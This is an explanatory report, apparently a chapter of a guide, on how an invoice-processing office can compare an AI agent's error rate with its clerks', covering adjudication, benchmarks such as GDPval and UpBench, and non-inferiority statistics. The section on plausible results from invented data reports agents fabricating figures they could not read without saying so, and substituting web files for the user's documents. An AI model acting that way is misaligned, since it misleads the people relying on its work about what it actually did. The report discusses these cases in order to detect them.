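Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the figures for the human process and the AI aren't comparable. Both were measured against an expert's review of 1,000 randomly chosen documents, 73 of which the expert marked relevant. In the human process, a document counted as found only if the older tool selected it and a junior reviewer then approved it, whereas the AI's selections counted without approval. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of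 the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no process that ended with their review could have found more than about 66%.

When Cormack and Grossman required the junior reviewers' approval for both tools, the older tool found 64% and the AI 59.5%. Without that approval, the older tool found 97.2% and the AI 88%. The AI's reported lead therefore came mostly from how the juniors judged relevance, not from better technology. An office choosing between people and an agent might still care about that lead, since the people missed more of what the expert wanted. But the AI selected more irrelevant documents, with a precision of 28.6% against 39.2% for the human process. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest, because they developed a rival method that does well in their analysis.

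They also warn against treating the expert as infallible. They measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers select divided by the number that at least one selects. The expert's overlap with the junior reviewers was 0.32. The AI's overlap with the expert was higher than that on a strict setting, at 0.42, and lower on the looser setting that produced the 88%, at 0.28. In an earlier study they cite, an expert judged the same documents twice, and the overlap between his two sets of judgements was only 0.60 to 0.81.

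*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to the invoice office, tested language models on lawyers' bills. On individual bill items, the best models scored 81% and the best group of human reviewers scored 43%, measured by F-score, which combines recall and precision. All the authors worked at Onit, a legal software company with a commercial interest in the result. The gap may reflect careless reviewers, or reviewers who read the billing rules differently from whoever set the correct answers, as happened in the Redgrave test. An office would need to look at the disputed items to find out which.

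### When several answers are acceptable

An invoice is either approved or rejected, but much office work has no single correct result. If clerks and an agent each wrote 1,000 rejection letters, probably no two would match, and the 0% agreement rate would not measure the letters' quality. Even when a person explicitly rejects an agent's output, that doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. At T-Tech, 37.2% of the rejections analysed reflected operators' preferences or optional steps.

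The adjudicator should therefore judge each result on its own. For a letter, the office might ask whether it names the right invoice, gives the true reason and tells the supplier what to do next. Each letter then passes or fails, so the office can fill in the same table of right and wrong as before.

When a task has many possible answers, the agent and the clerk can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the office assigns each invoice to one of 40 expense accounts. The agent chooses "travel", the clerk chooses "training", and the correct account is "equipment". This counts as one disagreement but contains two errors. An adjudicator who may only choose between the two answers would have to mark a wrong one correct, so the form needs a box for "neither". It also needs a box for "both", because some invoices might reasonably belong in either of two accounts.

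### Cases missing from the record

Some records show how a case turned out only if a person made a particular decision about it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court if released. Records of past releases therefore can't show whether a program would have been right to release the people whom judges detained. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists loan repayment, financial auditing and hiring among the other areas with this problem.

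In the invoice office, this problem arises if the manager judges decisions by what happened later, such as an auditor discovering a duplicate payment. Only invoices that the clerks approved can be judged this way. If the clerks and the agent each reject 1,000 invoices and disagree on 700, the agent would reject 350 that the clerks paid and pay 350 that the clerks rejected. The manager can use later events to check whether the agent's extra rejections were justified, but not to check its extra payments, where its mistakes would cost the office money.

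A common statistical remedy is to give more weight to pursued cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections of this type often fail. If clerks reject every invoice from an unknown supplier, for example, there are no similar paid invoices to weight more heavily. Unrecorded information is another problem. A clerk may have rejected an invoice after a phone call that isn't in the file, so a paid invoice that looks identical on paper may be quite different. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the person deciding saw more than the records contain, the data may support only a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

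De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases that experts decide consistently. If every experienced clerk would reject a certain type of invoice, the office could treat rejection as the correct answer even though nobody ever paid one and saw the result. This works only if the clerks agree because of relevant knowledge, not because they all follow the same mistaken rule.

Invoice rejections are easier to check than bail refusals because a senior clerk can usually tell from the order and delivery note whether a rejected invoice was valid, even though nobody paid it. The random sample for adjudication should therefore include rejected invoices as well as approved ones.

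### Plausible results from invented data

All of these checks compare results, but an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared the methods that people and agents used. The researchers hired 48 professionals, three for each of 16 tasks such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a web page, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. They recorded every action and screen, then used a language model to group the actions into steps they could compare.

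Human and agent workflows shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than those of the professionals.

In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and finished the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent struggled to extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for the reports and used the files it found instead. The switch may have done no harm because the reports were public, but a search for a company's private invoices would have found either nothing or the wrong documents.

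The summaries of the agents' steps didn't reveal the invented figures either. One step was labelled as extracting data from five receipts, although the agent had made up the five entries. An office that reads only an agent's account of its work could also miss invented data. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, warn that one misclassification missed early can invalidate a whole legal review of confidential documents.

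Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their success rates shouldn't be taken as current. But the weakness in the checking method doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the invoice agent can't read 200 scans, so it copies the amounts from the purchase orders and approves all 200 invoices. If the clerks approve 90% of the invoices, the agent agrees with them on 180. Even an adjudicator would find most of those 180 decisions correct. Yet the agent never compared the invoices with the orders, so it would also approve a blurred invoice for twice the agreed price.

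To catch this, the office has to check the evidence as well as the decision. The agent should log where on the scan it found each amount, and the senior clerk should open a random sample of scans to check that the amounts are there. The office can also raise the amounts and blur the scans on test copies of invoices, then run them through the agent. The agent should reject these copies or report that it can't read them. If it approves them, it is filling in the amounts from the order instead of reading the scans.

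## What does "average human performance" mean?

After adjudicating a sample, the invoice office finds that its clerks decide 5% of invoices wrongly and the agent 4%. On these figures, the agent passes the average-human benchmark, the rule that an agent is good enough when it performs at least as well as the average person doing the same work. But the 5% doesn't describe any particular clerk, and the same agent would fail if the average were calculated in other ways.

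### Several averages from one office

Suppose five clerks share the month's 10,000 invoices.

| Clerk | Invoices | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| B | 2,500 | 75 | 3% |
| C | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% |
| D | 1,500 | 105 | 7% |
| E | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The 5% is a pooled error rate, which counts every invoice equally. Averaging the five clerks' individual error rates gives 6.9%, because clerk E, a new recruit, then counts as much as clerk A, who is experienced and handles three times as many invoices. The median clerk, C, gets only 3.5% of invoices wrong.

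Suppose also that a supervisor reviews the clerks' decisions before they take effect and corrects 200 of the 500 errors. The office as a whole then gets 300 invoices wrong, or 3%.

| What the agent has to match | Human error rate | An agent with a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The mean clerk | 6.9% | Passes |
| All invoices pooled | 5% | Passes |
| The median clerk | 3.5% | Fails |
| Clerks and supervisor together | 3% | Fails |
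| The experienced professional | 2% | Fails |

A software company could truthfully advertise this agent as better than the average clerk, even though most of the clerks are better than the agent.

The right comparison depends on what the agent will replace. If it takes invoices at random from the whole stream, the office should compare it with the pooled rate. If it takes over only E's desk, the office should compare it with E. If its decisions will take effect without the supervisor's review, the office should compare it with the 3%, because an agent that makes fewer errors than the clerks can still make results worse once the review is gone. Comparing clerks with one another is fair only if they receive similar invoices. A might have a higher error rate than E because A got all the difficult ones.

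The choice of person matters in real studies too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. All three AI reviewers beat the lowest-rated human on every part of the measure, but they made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. A journal that cared mainly about avoiding false criticisms would therefore accept these systems in place of its weakest reviewer but not its best.

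### Measuring people on the same work

A human baseline measures how well people do on the task the agent will face. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, pointed out that machine learning researchers had no agreed way to produce one, and proposed some principles. Later recommendations are more specific. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) advises giving people the same instructions, response format and outside tools as the AI system, and using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

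That sample suits a paper about general human abilities, but not the invoice office. Most adults have never matched an invoice to a purchase order, so an agent could easily beat them and still be worse than every clerk. The office should compare the agent with people who do the job, give both the same invoices, documents and written rules, and have the senior clerk judge both sets of decisions in the same way.

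Matching the time is less straightforward. A clerk who normally has three minutes for an invoice will probably make fewer mistakes with ten. If the office wants to know what would happen after a handover, it should give the clerks their usual three minutes, however long the agent takes.

Instructions and tools can also raise or lower the human score. To set human baselines for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI testing organisation METR asked people to reach a set score on some tasks and to score as highly as they could in eight hours on others. For the second kind, METR used the average result as the pass mark for AI. People doing those tasks could use AI tools, which METR says may have raised their scores.

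A late 2026 example shows how much effort even a small baseline takes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI system can build working agents for business tasks. Two people who had not written the tasks attempted each one independently. They could question the same simulated business user as the AI and use an AI coding assistant. They had a flexible four-hour limit, and their work was scored the same way as the AI's. The AI did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks, including one on banking and one on compliance, it did no better than either, though neither side was consistently ahead.

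Two people are too few to say much about the average. The "stronger human" might be an excellent worker or an ordinary one who was lucky. The comparison may also overstate the AI's performance, because its score is an average over three successful builds and leaves out any failed attempts. Leaving out unfinished invoices would overstate the invoice agent's performance in the same way.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, would expose some of these problems. Developers who follow it report how many people took part and any important differences between the human and AI tests. They must also justify summarising human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the AI. An office could turn these rules into a one-page form and ask any supplier that claims "human-level" accuracy to fill it in.

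People work differently when they are observed, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Clerks who know that a senior colleague will recheck their invoices may slow down, particularly if they suspect that their jobs depend on the result. Suppose their error rate falls from 5% to 3.5% during the test. The agent, with an error rate of 4%, would fail, even though it would have made 100 fewer errors than the clerks in an ordinary month. A test can also underestimate how well people normally perform. Temporary workers hired for a test, using unfamiliar software and with no supplier to answer to, may do worse than the regular staff.

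The invoice office can avoid most of this by adjudicating a random sample of invoices that the clerks decided before anyone announced the test. But again, the file may not contain everything the clerk knew.

### The case for the average

The argument for the average-human benchmark is that an agent that beats it reduces errors straight away. The agent makes the wrong decision on 4% of invoices, compared with an average of 5% for the clerks. If the office replaces one of its five clerks, chosen at random, it can expect 20 fewer errors a month.

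That 20 is an average of five very different outcomes. Replacing clerk E would remove 150 errors, while replacing clerk A would add 60. Errors would rise in three of the five cases. An office should therefore start with the weakest work if it can, but one that cuts staff by leaving retirees' jobs unfilled will probably lose A first.

Insisting on a much better agent also means accepting more errors in the meantime. Suppose the office expects to have an agent with a 2% error rate in a year. If it leaves all the work to the clerks until then, it will make 6,000 errors during the year, 1,200 more than the 4,800 it would make using the present agent.

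Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made this argument about automated cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars onto the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in almost all the simulated futures, partly because Kalra and Groves assumed the early cars would keep improving once on the road.

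The argument is good, but it only partly applies to offices. Kalra and Groves counted deaths, so their measure already reflected how serious the accidents were. In an error rate, a misplaced decimal point counts as much as a payment to a fraudster. An office may also get some of the benefit now by having a clerk approve each of the agent's decisions.

Another weakness is that the average depends on how well the office manages its people. If better training brought clerk E's error rate down from 19% to 7%, the same as D's, the clerks would make 380 errors a month instead of 500. Their pooled error rate would be 3.8%, and the agent would no longer pass. An agent can therefore pass more easily in an office that trains its staff badly. Before treating 5% as the standard, a manager should find out how many of those errors the office could prevent cheaply without an agent.

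### When rarer errors cost more

Suppose each error by a clerk costs the office $100 to fix. At a 5% error rate, that comes to $5 per invoice. Suppose 39 of every 40 errors by the agent also cost $100, but the fortieth costs $4,000, perhaps because the agent paid a forged invoice that any clerk would have questioned. The agent's average error then costs $197.50. At a 4% error rate, that comes to $7.90 per invoice, which is 58% more than the clerks' errors cost, even though the agent makes fewer of them.

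Over a month, the clerks' errors cost $50,000 and the agent's cost $79,000. Ten of the agent's 400 errors account for over half of its total. If only two of the 400 were this expensive, the agent's errors would cost $47,800, less than the clerks'. With three, they would cost $51,700, more than the clerks'. The decision therefore depends on a handful of cases that have almost no effect on the error rate.

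Expensive errors are also easy to miss. If the senior clerk adjudicates 1,000 invoices, about 40 of the agent's decisions will be wrong. There is a 36% chance that none of those 40 errors is expensive, in which case the agent would seem to cost $4 per invoice.

People make expensive mistakes too, so looking only for the agent's would bias the comparison against it. The office should put a cost on every error it finds, whoever made it. It should also set two limits in its gate, one for all errors and a much tighter one for the few types it can't tolerate, such as payments to the wrong account. A random sample will contain few of these, so the office may also have to test for them directly with forged or altered invoices.

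### When one mistake repeats

Five clerks tend to make different mistakes, because they differ in experience and habits. An agent handles every invoice with the same model and instructions, so whatever misleads it once may mislead it again. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices and prints the deposit where the total used to be. One or two of the clerks might misread the new layout until a colleague noticed, but the agent could misread 1,200 invoices in the same month.

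An annual average hides this. If the agent makes 300 errors a month for eleven months and 1,500 in the month of the redesign, its total for the year is 4,800, or 4%, still below the clerks' 6,000. But in the month of the redesign it gets 15% of invoices wrong, three times the clerks' rate. If the office has only enough staff to correct 600 invoices a month, that month could overwhelm it.

When an AI agent repeats a mistake, whoever finds the cause can usually trace the other instances, as with fixed-rule software. Clerks' errors are scattered, so the office has to find them one at a time. Repeated mistakes are most dangerous when nobody notices them for months.

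Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two clerks decide every invoice independently and each is wrong on 5%, both will be wrong on only 25 of the 10,000. An agent and a copy of it that makes identical mistakes will both be wrong on 400. Using a different company's model for the second opinion should help, but probably less than a manager might hope.

Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews suggests how similar different models can be. Their AI reviewers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues concluded that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of views. The figures cover both correct and wrong criticisms, so they don't measure how often the models share an error. But reviewers who notice the same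 things will often overlook the same things, which makes a second reviewer less useful for catching what the first one missed.

### GDPval and the experienced professional

Most offices have never measured their own clerks' performance, so they may turn to published comparisons between AI and professionals. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. To qualify, an occupation had to consist mainly of work on a computer.

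People who do these jobs wrote the tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times before OpenAI accepted it.

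For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. An expert in the same occupation received the request and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The model "wins" if the grader prefers its work to the human's and "ties" if the grader considers them equally good. GDPval's best-known figure is the sum of wins and ties. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%, so graders preferred the human's work in 52.4% of comparisons.

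A model that equals professionals will score above 50% on this measure, because ties count in its favour. If a model is exactly as good as the experts and graders call 20% of comparisons ties, it will win 40%, lose 40% and score 60% for wins plus ties. A model with the same share of ties that scores only 50% wins 30% of comparisons and loses 50%. It therefore helps to see wins separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the win rate by default on its GDPval page and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

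Neither figure measures how much better or worse the work was. A report with an ugly heading and a report with invented sales figures can each count as one loss. A win also doesn't prove that the work was fit to use, because the expert's version might have been poor. So the invoice office can't convert a GDPval score into an error rate or a cost.

Graders also rewarded appearance, not only accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and was particularly strong in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a prompt that included, among other things, an instruction to check its files carefully. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 45% on Excel files.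 An office that needs correct decisions in a database, where layout doesn't matter, can't assume that the overall winner would be its best choice.

The grading had some problems that an office would also face in adjudication. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the verdicts depended a good deal on who was judging. Graders may also have recognised some of the AI work, since Claude's was often written in the first person and Grok's occasionally included its name.

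The people in GDPval are closer to clerk A than to the average clerk. OpenAI selected them for experience and professional recognition, so matching their work is a higher standard than matching the average person in the occupation. But the tasks were easier than real jobs in some ways. Each request contained everything needed to complete it, and the model had one attempt with no conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires much unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Those exclusions would cover much of an invoice clerk's day.

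### Newer scores and better-equipped people

The launch results are out of date. The latest scores against professionals' work on OpenAI's measure appear to be those in the company's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for wins and ties, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. GPT-5.5 therefore lost 15.1% of comparisons, and it won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than about 70% of the total.

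This is strong evidence that leading models can match experienced professionals on well-specified documents, though the figures come from a company that sells one of the models. The choice of grader also matters, because OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on only 66% of comparisons in the original study, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider it a full substitute for them.

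Some newer scores use GDPval's tasks but no longer compare models with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives each model an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often graders will prefer one model's work to the other's. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Under the usual Elo formula, graders should prefer Claude's work in about 82% of comparisons between the two. Because the scale is set relative to another model, the ratings don't measure whether either model matches a person.

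An earlier version of the test did include people. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a scale that set human performance at 1,000, but other AI models judged the work and so determined each model's rating. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor on that version, so a newer model won't necessarily improve on April's result.

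Professionals now have AI tools too. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared work by the AI model GLM 5.2 on the 220 GDPval tasks with work by experts working alone and by experts using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the unaided ones. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time, so replacing them would save less time.

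An AI model did the judging in this study too, and it agreed with human experts on just 23 of the 32 comparisons that Zeinali and colleagues checked. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the comparison is right for many offices. If the clerks already use an AI assistant, the office should compare its agent with a clerk who has one. A baseline from before the clerks had the assistant would set the standard too low.

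### Results for administrative work

Published results for ordinary office work look much worse than the GDPval scores. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that administrative support came last in a test by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with two of the three AI models completing only 6% of jobs. The figures come from *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Upwork's own researchers.

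The study used 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, limited to simple ones with a fixed price and clear requirements. Experienced freelancers divided each job into 5 to 20 criteria and marked which were critical or important. Other freelancers could then use the criteria to grade the AI's work. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and every important criterion. After a failure, the agent could receive a freelancer's comments and try again.

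| Model | Admin support, alone | Admin support, after feedback | Accounting and consulting, alone | Accounting and consulting, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 18% | 21% | 31% |

Most of the administrative jobs involved data entry or transcription, which managers often expect to automate first. But the three agents had no web access and only basic tools for reading text and saving files, and newer models have since overtaken them, so these results probably understate what a well-equipped agent could do in late 2026. However, Upwork excluded more complex jobs, which according to People Managing People make up most of the work on the platform.

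The gains after feedback are also hard to interpret. People Managing People points out that the researchers didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Upwork sells combinations of human and AI work, so it has an interest in showing that human advice helps.

The more serious gap for the average-human benchmark is that nobody scored people on the same criteria. The graders did not see the original freelancers' work. Clients had accepted and paid for it, but a client may accept work that misses a requirement or two. This matters because a job counts as complete only if it meets every required criterion. If a job has ten required criteria and a careful freelancer meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the freelancer will complete only about 60% of jobs by this standard.

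A score of 6% is poor, and paid freelancers probably wouldn't do as badly. But the study can't show whether they would have scored 95%, 60% or lower, so it can't show how far the agents were from the human average. An office that wants to use this kind of scoring should have the same people grade some of its clerks' finished work alongside the agent's, without knowing whose work is whose.

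## How much evidence shows that an agent matches people?

Once a senior clerk has judged the same kind of work done by the agent and by the clerks, the invoice office has an error rate for each. Both rates come from samples, and other samples would give slightly different rates. The office therefore has to decide how many invoices to check before relying on the comparison, and how much worse than the clerks it will allow the agent to be.

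### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the clerks decide 200 invoices and get 10 wrong (5%), while the agent decides another 200 and gets 16 wrong (8%). If the clerks and the agent were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by luck about 22% of the time. Under an ordinary significance test, a difference is significant only if that figure is below 5%, so the manager reports "no significant difference".

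The report is accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent is as good as the clerks. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.8 percentage points better than the clerks to 7.8 points worse. At the worse end, the office would make 780 extra errors a month. If the agent's true error rate is 8%, a test of this size will miss the difference about three times in four. If an office accepts "no significant difference" as a pass, almost any agent can pass when the office tests few enough invoices.

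Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 in which researchers investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed it because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

*Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery* describes a trial that avoided treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of equivalence. The researchers compared problem drinkers who used a mutual-help group with others who also used a web application, and found no significant difference on any measure. They had also decided how large a shortfall they would accept, which was 3.12 points for the percentage of days without alcohol. Those who also used the application improved by 3.32 points less, with a 90%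 interval from 11.78 points less to 5.13 points more. The interval extended far past the limit, so the trial had not shown that the combination was as good as the mutual-help group alone.

### The non-inferiority test

*Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, points out that no finite sample can prove two error rates exactly equal. A non-inferiority test is therefore designed to show only that the agent is not worse than people by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The office sets this margin before the test, as the largest shortfall it will accept.

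The test reverses the starting assumption. With a margin of one percentage point, the office assumes that the agent's error rate is at least one point higher than the clerks' unless the data give strong enough evidence against this. The office calculates the 95% confidence interval for the agent's error rate minus the clerks', and the agent passes if the whole interval lies below one point. An agent exactly one point worse than the clerks has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

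| Test | Agent's error rate minus clerks', 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test, one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 invoices each, 8% against 5% | −1.8 to +7.8 points | No significant difference | Not passed |
| 10,000 each, both 5% | −0.6 to +0.6 | No significant difference | Passed |
| 100,000 each, 5.3% against 5% | +0.1 to +0.5 | Agent significantly worse | Passed |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the second row provides good evidence. In the third row, the agent is almost certainly worse than the clerks, but the difference is smaller than the limit the office had said it would accept.

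Medical researchers often don't require a new treatment to be better than the existing one. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives two reasons. The new treatment may have other advantages, such as needing less monitoring, and when the existing treatment already works well, proving a small improvement can require an impossibly large trial. Both reasons also apply when an office is deciding whether an agent that is cheaper or faster than its clerks must also do the work better.

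### Choosing the margin

Choosing a margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. In the invoice office, a one-point margin means accepting up to 100 extra errors a month. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says that researchers should specify and justify the margin beforehand. Otherwise, a manager who sees an interval ending at 1.3 points could set the margin at 1.5 so that the agent passes.

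That paper also sets an upper limit on the margin in medical trials. The margin should be smaller than the benefit the existing treatment has reliably shown over a placebo, because otherwise a new treatment could pass without doing any good. The office can apply the same reasoning. If 1,000 of its 10,000 invoices deserve rejection, a program that approves everything is wrong on 10%. The clerks are wrong on 5%, so their checking lowers the error rate by five points. With a margin of six points, the program that approves everything could pass.

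A fixed margin also becomes more lenient when the test invoices are easy. If the clerks get only 1% of them wrong, an agent with nearly twice their error rate is still within one point. The sample therefore needs the same proportions of easy and hard invoices as the office's real work. The office should also compare each new version of the agent with the clerks, not with the previous version. Otherwise, three replacements in a row, each just under one point worse than the last, would raise the error rate by almost three points.

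### How many invoices the test needs

When both sides have the same true error rate p, and m is the margin, the number of invoices needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an agent that is worse than the clerks by the full margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives the test 90% power, so an agent exactly as good as the clerks passes nine times in ten. With a 5% error rate and a one-point margin, the office needs about 10,000 invoices in each group. A two-point margin needs about 2,500, and a half-point margin about 40,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of invoices because the formula squares the margin.

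Showing that an agent matches the clerks takes less evidence if it is actually better than they are. If its true error rate is 4% and theirs is 5%, about 2,300 invoices in each group are enough to show that it is at most one percentage point worse. Showing that it is better would take about 9,000 in each group.

The formula assumes that the result on one invoice gives no information about the result on the next. But an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the office learns less from 20 invoices from one supplier than from 20 from different suppliers. If every supplier sends 20 invoices and results within a supplier have a correlation of 0.1, the office needs 2.9 times as many invoices, or about 29,000 in each group. Sampling more suppliers, with fewer invoices from each, reduces the number needed.

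### Giving both sides the same invoices

With two separate groups of 10,000 invoices, the senior clerk would have to decide all 20,000. The office can avoid most of this work by giving the agent and the people the same 10,000, as shadow mode already does. Mistakes they share don't change the difference between their error rates, so the senior clerk only has to decide the invoices on which they disagree.

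In the adjudicated month described earlier, there were 700 of these. Only the agent was wrong on 300, and only the clerks were wrong on 400. The agent's error rate is therefore lower by (400 − 300)/10,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from sample to sample, is

√(400 + 300 − (400 − 300)²/10,000) / 10,000

or about 0.26 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.5 points in the agent's favour. The agent passes with a one-point margin, and the office can also say that it did better than the clerks on that month's invoices.

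Two separate groups with the same error rates would have given an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, so pairing improves precision only a little here. It helps more when the two sides tend to fail on the same invoices, because a hard invoice then adds an error to both counts. If their mistakes were independent, pairing would not improve precision, though it would still spare the senior clerk most of the work.

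To plan a paired test, the office must estimate how often the agent and the human will disagree. If they disagree on 7% of invoices and their true error rates are equal, the office needs about 7,400 invoices for a margin of one percentage point. The senior clerk decides the disagreements, about 515 invoices.

### When no serious error turns up

A sample may contain no rare, expensive mistakes, such as paying a forged invoice. By the rule of three, if an office checks n cases and finds no serious error, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 cases is therefore still consistent with a rate of one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean cases in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

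In the invoice office, an error rate of one in 1,000 means ten errors a month. In the earlier cost example, ten errors of $4,000 each made the agent more expensive than the clerks, but two did not. To rule out more than two such errors a month, the office would need the agent to process 15,000 invoices without one. An agent that averages one a month would have only a 22% chance of doing that.

The rule also depends on how well the checks detect errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the senior clerk recognises only half of all forgeries, finding none in 3,000 invoices puts the upper limit at one in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 60 of the 3,000 invoices came from new suppliers,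 the limit for new suppliers is 3/60, or 5%.

### More than one chance to pass

An office that checks the results every week and stops as soon as the agent passes will approve too many bad agents. If it checks after each of five equal batches, an agent exactly at the margin passes about 7% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The simplest solution is to check once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. An office that wants five checks can instead allow a 0.5% chance of a false pass at each, which keeps the total below 2.5%. It would then need about 14,100 invoices in each group, instead of 10,000, to keep 90% power at the last check. It can always stop early if the agent is doing badly, since that cannot approve a bad agent.

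Testing new versions also raises the chance that an agent passes by luck. If the office tests ten versions, all exactly at the margin and each on fresh invoices, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same invoices is worse, because whoever adjusts the agent will gradually fit it to those invoices. This is why *READY or Not* qualifies an agent on held-out cases.

Each type of invoice needs its own test because an average can hide a high error rate on one type. An agent that gets 40 of 200 credit notes wrong (20%) and 360 of the other 9,800 invoices wrong has an overall error rate of 4%. But if the office tests eight types and automates whichever ones pass, an agent that is exactly at the margin on all eight has an 18% chance of wrongly passing at least one test. If the agent must instead pass all eight, an agent that is as good as the clerks on each type will succeed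 only 43% of the time, even with 90% power per test.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled software, addresses the first of these problems. It tests whether each of nine agents is non-inferior to top human performers on two challenges, meaning no more than one point worse on a scale of understanding. The study corrects these 18 tests jointly using the false discovery rate, the expected share of false passes among all passes, and an office could do the same.

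No correction makes up for a lack of cases. An office with 200 credit notes a month would need more than four years to collect 10,000. For types with so few cases, the office has to accept a wider margin or leave the work with the clerks.

Even a clear pass applies only to invoices like those in the test. *Suitability Filter* (2025) adapts the non-inferiority test to check whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, does worse on a user's data than on its original test data. The method estimates the probability that each answer is correct and compares the averages for the two datasets. This takes much less work than adjudication, but the estimates could be too high if an agent is confidently wrong about a new type of invoice.

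### Consistency over repeated attempts

An agent may decide the same invoice differently on two occasions. People who test agents measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is much easier to achieve.)

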